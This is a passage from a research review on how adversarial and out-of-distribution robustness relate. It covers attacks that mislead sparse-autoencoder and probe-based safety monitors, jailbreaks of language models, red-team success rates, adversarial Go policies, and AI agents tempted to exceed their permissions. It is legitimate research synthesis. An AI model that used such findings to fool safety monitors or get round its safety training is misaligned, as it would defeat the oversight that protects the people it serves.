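The robust model needed far fewer connections to explain nearly all of the behaviour, but more to explain it roughly. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other attack strengths and training text. This is direct evidence that adversarial training can make a mechanism easier to recover, though it comes from one task in a very small model. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model performed worse, so it is less clear what its smaller circuit there shows.

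Some evidence also suggests the reverse, that making models more interpretable can make them more robust. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reports that training image classifiers to have stable explanations made them highly robust. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), a model designed to be interpretable, which predicts the emotions in music, was about as robust as adversarially trained models even though it wasn't trained on attacks.

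### Robust networks can still disagree with people

If robust networks used the same features as people, they should also sort unfamiliar images into similar categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images on which robust networks disagreed. They chose two classifiers, f and g, and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for f and "race car" for g. They then searched an image generator's inputs for a picture x that minimised

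−log f(lion | x) − log g(race car | x).

This sum is small only if each classifier is confident in its own target. The generator produced object-like pictures, so the test avoided static and other images that people can't recognise.

The researchers formed six pairs from four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair, they produced three images for every combination of two target classes from a set of eight, 1,008 images in total. Sixty people judged the images by choosing between the two target classes, and each image was judged by ten people. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual participant's choice.

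| Predictor | Agreement with a participant |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images designed using that classifier | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The four classifiers, on images designed using two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants | about 86% |

The four classifiers had to average about 50%, because the two behind each image always gave opposite answers and every human choice matched exactly one of them. It is still informative that none stood out, since a classifier with categories like ours could have scored about 86% while the others fell below half. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, each classifier agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time.

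The other 17 classifiers are better evidence of a general difference, because the researchers didn't use them to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, 14 percentage points less than participants agreed with one another. Classifiers that were more robust to attacks did not agree with people more often. However, the images had confused similar networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

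Reznik and colleagues didn't test any ordinarily trained networks, so their study can't show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people. They cite earlier work on digits and CIFAR-10 in which people usually sided with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. So a robust network can be more like people than an ordinary network and still differ from them considerably.

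This is compatible with readable gradients. Most of the gradient pictures come from images close to the training photographs. Adversarial training gives no direct guidance about where to draw the boundary between lions and race cars among strange pictures that are less like those photographs. Someone who trusted a robust network because its gradients looked sensible could be badly wrong about its answers on those strange pictures.

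### Can small changes mislead the tools?

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's answer, often using the gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that an ordinary network's gradient can change a lot between an image and its FGSM version. Two cat photographs that look identical to us could therefore produce very different maps, which makes it doubtful that either map explains how the network recognises cats.

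The same sensitivity could help detect attacks, even if a map is a poor explanation. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* argues, from theory and experiments, that an attacker will struggle to hide an adversarial change from a network's explanations if we compare those explanations using a suitable measure.

Sparse autoencoders, which turn a language model's activations into a short list of labelled features, have a similar problem. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single token (a word or part of a word) to alter this list as much as possible. Only about 20% to 30% of the most active features stayed the same. Other one-token changes nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text.

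Li and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the language model's own activations had changed as much. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, and these probes were trained on broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less. The activations evidently still contained this information even though the list of features had changed. However, a probe for one broad concept can't show whether finer details survived.

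Even a non-adversarial change, replacing one word with a synonym, removed about 30% of the overlap, although it didn't turn on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues had selected. Here, as with noisy images, a tool that an attacker can easily mislead also responds too strongly to ordinary variation.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same instability in five families of language models. In their example, a safety auditor reads the features for a request about growing a pathogen and blocks it. After a slight rewording, the main features describe workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after a change as

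J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 for identical sets and 0.33 when the sets share ten features. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym lowered J to 0.27, and a full paraphrase lowered it to 0.05. A newer model, Gemma 2 2B, did better, with values of 0.62 and 0.33.

Some of this instability may come from the language model rather than the autoencoder. Ladner and Althoff found that changing one word altered the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so we should expect some of its features to change too. They also retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to stay accurate across a range of perturbed activations. This lowered the upper bound they could prove on its error by about 90%, but they still couldn't guarantee that more than two or three of the top 20 features would survive an attack. A more faithful autoencoder may just reflect the model's own instability more accurately.

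This is a practical example of combining adversarial search with the study of a network's internals. Casper and colleagues note that all eleven proposals in a well-known overview of how to build safe advanced AI call for adversarial robustness, interpretability tools or both. Together, they might expose harmful behaviour that a model shows only in rare situations. Ladner and Althoff's experiments demonstrate a better tool but do not show it finding such behaviour, so this benefit is still mostly theoretical.

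### Probes on unfamiliar text

Linear probes often fail when the text differs from their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes that learned to distinguish true statements from false ones but failed on simple negations. The probes may have detected something that correlated with truth in the training examples.

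Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar shortcut in probes for harmful requests. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts in one set that sounded alarming but were harmless. Like the sofa in the cat photographs, the alarming words usually accompany what the probe is meant to detect but aren't part of it. The same probes still worked on newer models built from the original one, so a probe that works on a new model may still fail on new kinds of text.

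When a probe fails, the model's activations may still contain the information it needs. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct did worse on new tasks, especially those with long answers. New probes trained on those tasks worked well, so the activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but in a different way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations, which are both common when people use Google's models.

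Probes can still work when inputs change, though. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model confuses which facts in a text belong to which person or thing. In all six models, the probes detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, even when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information. Each change affected only one aspect of an artificial task, so the shifts were probably milder than those in everyday use.

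The probes barely responded to Li and colleagues' attacks, but this is weak evidence that probes are more trustworthy than sparse autoencoders. The attacks targeted the autoencoders, and a probe is itself a classifier that an attacker could target directly. The result also does little to show that probes are reliable on unfamiliar text, where they can fail without any attack.

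## Do language models and game-playing systems show the same two weaknesses together?

In the board game Go, the two weaknesses are hard to tell apart. Adversarial search found rare but legal positions that even superhuman programs misjudge. In language models, scores for adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness tend to rise together, though this may mostly show that some models are better overall. Since early 2026, models have improved much faster on unfamiliar tasks than image classifiers have against attacks.

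### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much KataGo searches.

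In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
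|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they show that even an enormous search didn't remove the weakness.

Human amateurs beat the adversary, but it wins against KataGo by luring KataGo into building a large group of stones in a closed loop, then capturing the group. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win. It often doesn't predict the capture until one move before it happens.

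A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against programs this strong.

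### Training on the losing positions

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its training games from these positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the new networks at only 32 visits. But after further training against such networks, the adversary used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program.

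| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from looped positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from looped positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries won with loops. In the repeated rounds of attack and defence, each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. The 81% result came from a separate adversary that needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the final defender. Learning to beat a known attack therefore didn't protect defenders against new attacks of the same general kind.

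More search by KataGo made these attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, although another adversary still won 42% at 65,536. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks use a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. The vision transformer processes the board differently and still lost to loops, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may rarely explore strategies it doesn't already use.

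### Why Go fits the out-of-distribution account

The adversary reaches the looped positions through legal moves, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* notes that these positions rarely occur in human games, although a simple strategy can produce them reliably. The attack is therefore a search for outliers that the program handles badly. It has more in common with ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult but unaltered photographs, than with PGD.

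This makes Go the best case for the view that the two weaknesses are the same flaw. Go also shows how an attacker can make a rare failure common. If a program misjudges one position in a million, ordinary opponents will hardly notice, but an opponent who can steer towards that position will win most games.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the errors. The program had trained on many loops over repeated rounds, yet it still misjudged new ones that differed in size and in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, so the network apparently learned particular loops instead of the general idea. More examples would help only if they covered enough variations.

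An adversary using a different exploit, one without loops, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then needed to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the move illegal. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed. More search protected better against this exploit than against loops.

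Some evidence also suggests where the error arises. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the loop. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on looped positions changed the same channels. Researchers can now look for the faulty rule in those channels, but they don't yet know what the rule is.

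### Does safety training cover too few kinds of input?

A language model learns its general abilities from an enormous variety of text. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to train it to decline harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed that these two stages generalise differently and called this "mismatched generalization". A request can be familiar enough for the model to understand but unlike anything in its safety training, so the model answers when it should decline. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as overfitting to the patterns in the safety examples.

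If this is right, successful attacks on safety training are out-of-distribution failures in which the input is unlike the safety training data but similar to data from the rest of the model's training. But *Jailbroken* offers a second explanation, that the goals of being helpful and being safe conflict. This conflict could cause errors even on familiar kinds of request, so a successful attack doesn't by itself support the coverage hypothesis.

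Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 language models on several categories of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do what its safety training forbids. The gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 47.0 percentage points for jailbreaks, compared with 13.6 points for unfamiliar writing styles and typing errors. We would expect the larger gap if safety training covered some kinds of input and not others, although some categories may simply be harder.

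Safety can also fail to carry over when nobody is attacking. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this isn't only a matter of too little training. They analysed a simplified control problem in which a system receives a task t and must find the best controller K(t). The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number C for which

‖K(t₁) − K(t₂)‖ ≤ C · ‖t₁ − t₂‖

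holds for every pair of tasks. A larger C means that a small change in the task can require a larger change in behaviour. They proved that in many cases C is higher when the controller must also be safe. A model could therefore learn to perform new tasks well before it learns to perform them safely, even from equally varied examples.

Other results are more encouraging. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained AI agents on tasks in which exceeding their permissions could be profitable. The training reduced violations on 24 new tasks, including some with the permissions worded differently. The agents had trained with one overall limit, but they also respected separate limits for individual accounts. They used wider permissions when given them, so the training hadn't just made them more cautious. Safety training can evidently generalise to some changes, but these tests did not include an attacker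 searching for changes it doesn't cover.

### Do the two scores rise together?

Text has no standard perturbation budget like 8/255. Deniz and colleagues measured adversarial robustness with fixed sets of texts that had been reworded to mislead a model about, for example, sentiment or whether two sentences mean the same thing. They measured out-of-distribution robustness with sentiment questions about texts that had typos or imitated tweets, the Bible or Shakespeare.

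Across the 121 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83), so either score accounts for about 56% of the variation in the other. Taori and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between different kinds of robustness in image classifiers, but they first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. Deniz and colleagues didn't, so their correlation partly reflects the fact that models that are better at judging sentiment tend to score higher on both tests.

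General ability probably explains much of the correlation between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness. Scores for avoiding false statements and for writing secure code had almost the same correlation, 0.73, and few people would take that as evidence of one specific flaw. Among the 20 models with the best overall scores, which differ less in ability, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness is only about 0.52.

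Jailbreak resistance shows no such link in these 20 models. Its correlation with out-of-distribution robustness is about −0.45, but this mostly reflects five Qwen3.5 models, which resisted almost every jailbreak and did relatively poorly on unfamiliar styles. Without them, the correlation is about −0.14. This result doesn't refute the coverage hypothesis, because a model can handle Shakespearean English well and still have gaps in its safety training.

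One intervention damaged both kinds of robustness at once. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on answers written by DeepSeek-R1 lowered its adversarial score from 56.9 to 2.6 and its out-of-distribution score from 79.4 to 10.0. Deniz and colleagues explain this by the training loss,

E[−log p(y | x)],

where y is the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote in response to x. The loss keeps falling as the probability of that exact text approaches one. They argue that this makes the model's decisions so sharp that slight changes to the input can reverse them.

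That would be a common cause, but a simpler possibility is that the test cut the model off before it answered. Guessing whether a text is positive or negative should be right about half the time, so a score of 10 suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. The test limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few for a model trained to reason at length. R1-Qwen3-8B, another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, did not collapse, scoring 65.6 and 86.4.

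The scores have other limits. The altered texts were not tailored to each model, so a stronger attack could lower the adversarial scores. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes plenty of Shakespeare and tweets, so these styles may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on it.

### Consistent answers are not the same as resistance to attack

Language models sometimes give different answers when a question's wording or layout changes. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, measured this with nine models on six datasets. They presented each question in 24 ways, for example by paraphrasing it, changing the examples that came with it or adding a random string. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

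Consistency rose almost one for one with performance, which explained 92.4% of its variation. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. High accuracy alone wouldn't produce this much consistency, because a model with an independent 96% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 24 right only 38% of the time.

However, performance doesn't fully determine consistency. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differed by one point in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

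Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that robustness to such variations may need less separate attention as models master more tasks. They didn't test strong adversarial attacks, and the 24 variations were not chosen to cause errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction formally. It defines adversarial robustness as

1 − sup over a of Risk(a, f),

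where f is the model, a is any permitted attack and "sup" selects the most damaging one. A separate measure describes how little the model's output changes under small changes to the input. A model could score very well on the second measure and badly on the first, just as KataGo beats nearly every opponent except one trained to exploit it.

### Has adversarial robustness kept pace?

Models have improved very quickly on unfamiliar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

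Image classifiers have improved much more slowly against attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and the most robust was a 2023 model with 70.69% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 review reached 75.28%, so the share of images on which the best model fails under attack has fallen by only about a sixth, from 29% to 25%. Bunzel also found that robust models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design.

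Models that describe images in words remain vulnerable to even smaller changes. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) made three open models misdescribe photographs using L∞ budgets of 0.002 to 0.005. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about 0.5 to 1.3 of the 255 colour steps. Qwen2.5-VL was affected most, although it is more than a year newer than LLaVA-1.5, one of the other two. All three models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

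Making such a model more robust to attacks doesn't necessarily prepare it for difficult natural images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found that versions of CLIP designed to resist adversarial attacks could do worse on "natural adversarial" tests, including ImageNet-A. Similarly, in ordinary image classifiers, robustness to attacks transfers only weakly to natural distribution shifts.

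Language models have improved more, but unevenly. The table compares older and newer models from the same companies, using Deniz and colleagues' scores out of 100. The tests of proprietary models date from late 2025, so they don't cover the strongest models of 2026.

| Models compared | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.7 → 61.6 | 87.0 → 88.1 | 70.5 → 98.5 |
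| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 → 77.2 | 88.3 → 91.6 | 49.7 → 70.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 Fast | 66.3 → 70.3 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 47.4 → 73.2 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini | 62.6 → 71.6 | 86.9 → 89.5 | 51.4 → 90.2 |

Jailbreak resistance rose by 21 to 39 points, far more than the other two scores, probably because the developers had worked on it directly. Claude's jailbreak resistance rose by 28 points while its adversarial robustness fell slightly, so the two kinds of resistance to deliberate attack don't always improve together either.

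Later models have not improved steadily. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Claude Fable 5, but 8.19% against the updated Fable 5.1. Part of the increase came from fewer refusals. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. For one family of attacks, though, the success rate was still higher against Fable 5.1 when counting only the prompts that the models answered. Fable 5.1 was also safer than Fable 5 in at least one category of harm, which the average does not show.

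FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff worked on both Go studies, had warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average performance. The figures for image classifiers fit that warning well. The language-model figures are harder to interpret, partly because other language models usually judge whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with 6,642 human-checked labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. Attacks and different models' writing styles produce text unlike the text used to validate the judges. Many attacks also appeared more successful than they were because the judges labelled harmless answers as harmful. Distribution shift can therefore distort measurements of adversarial robustness.
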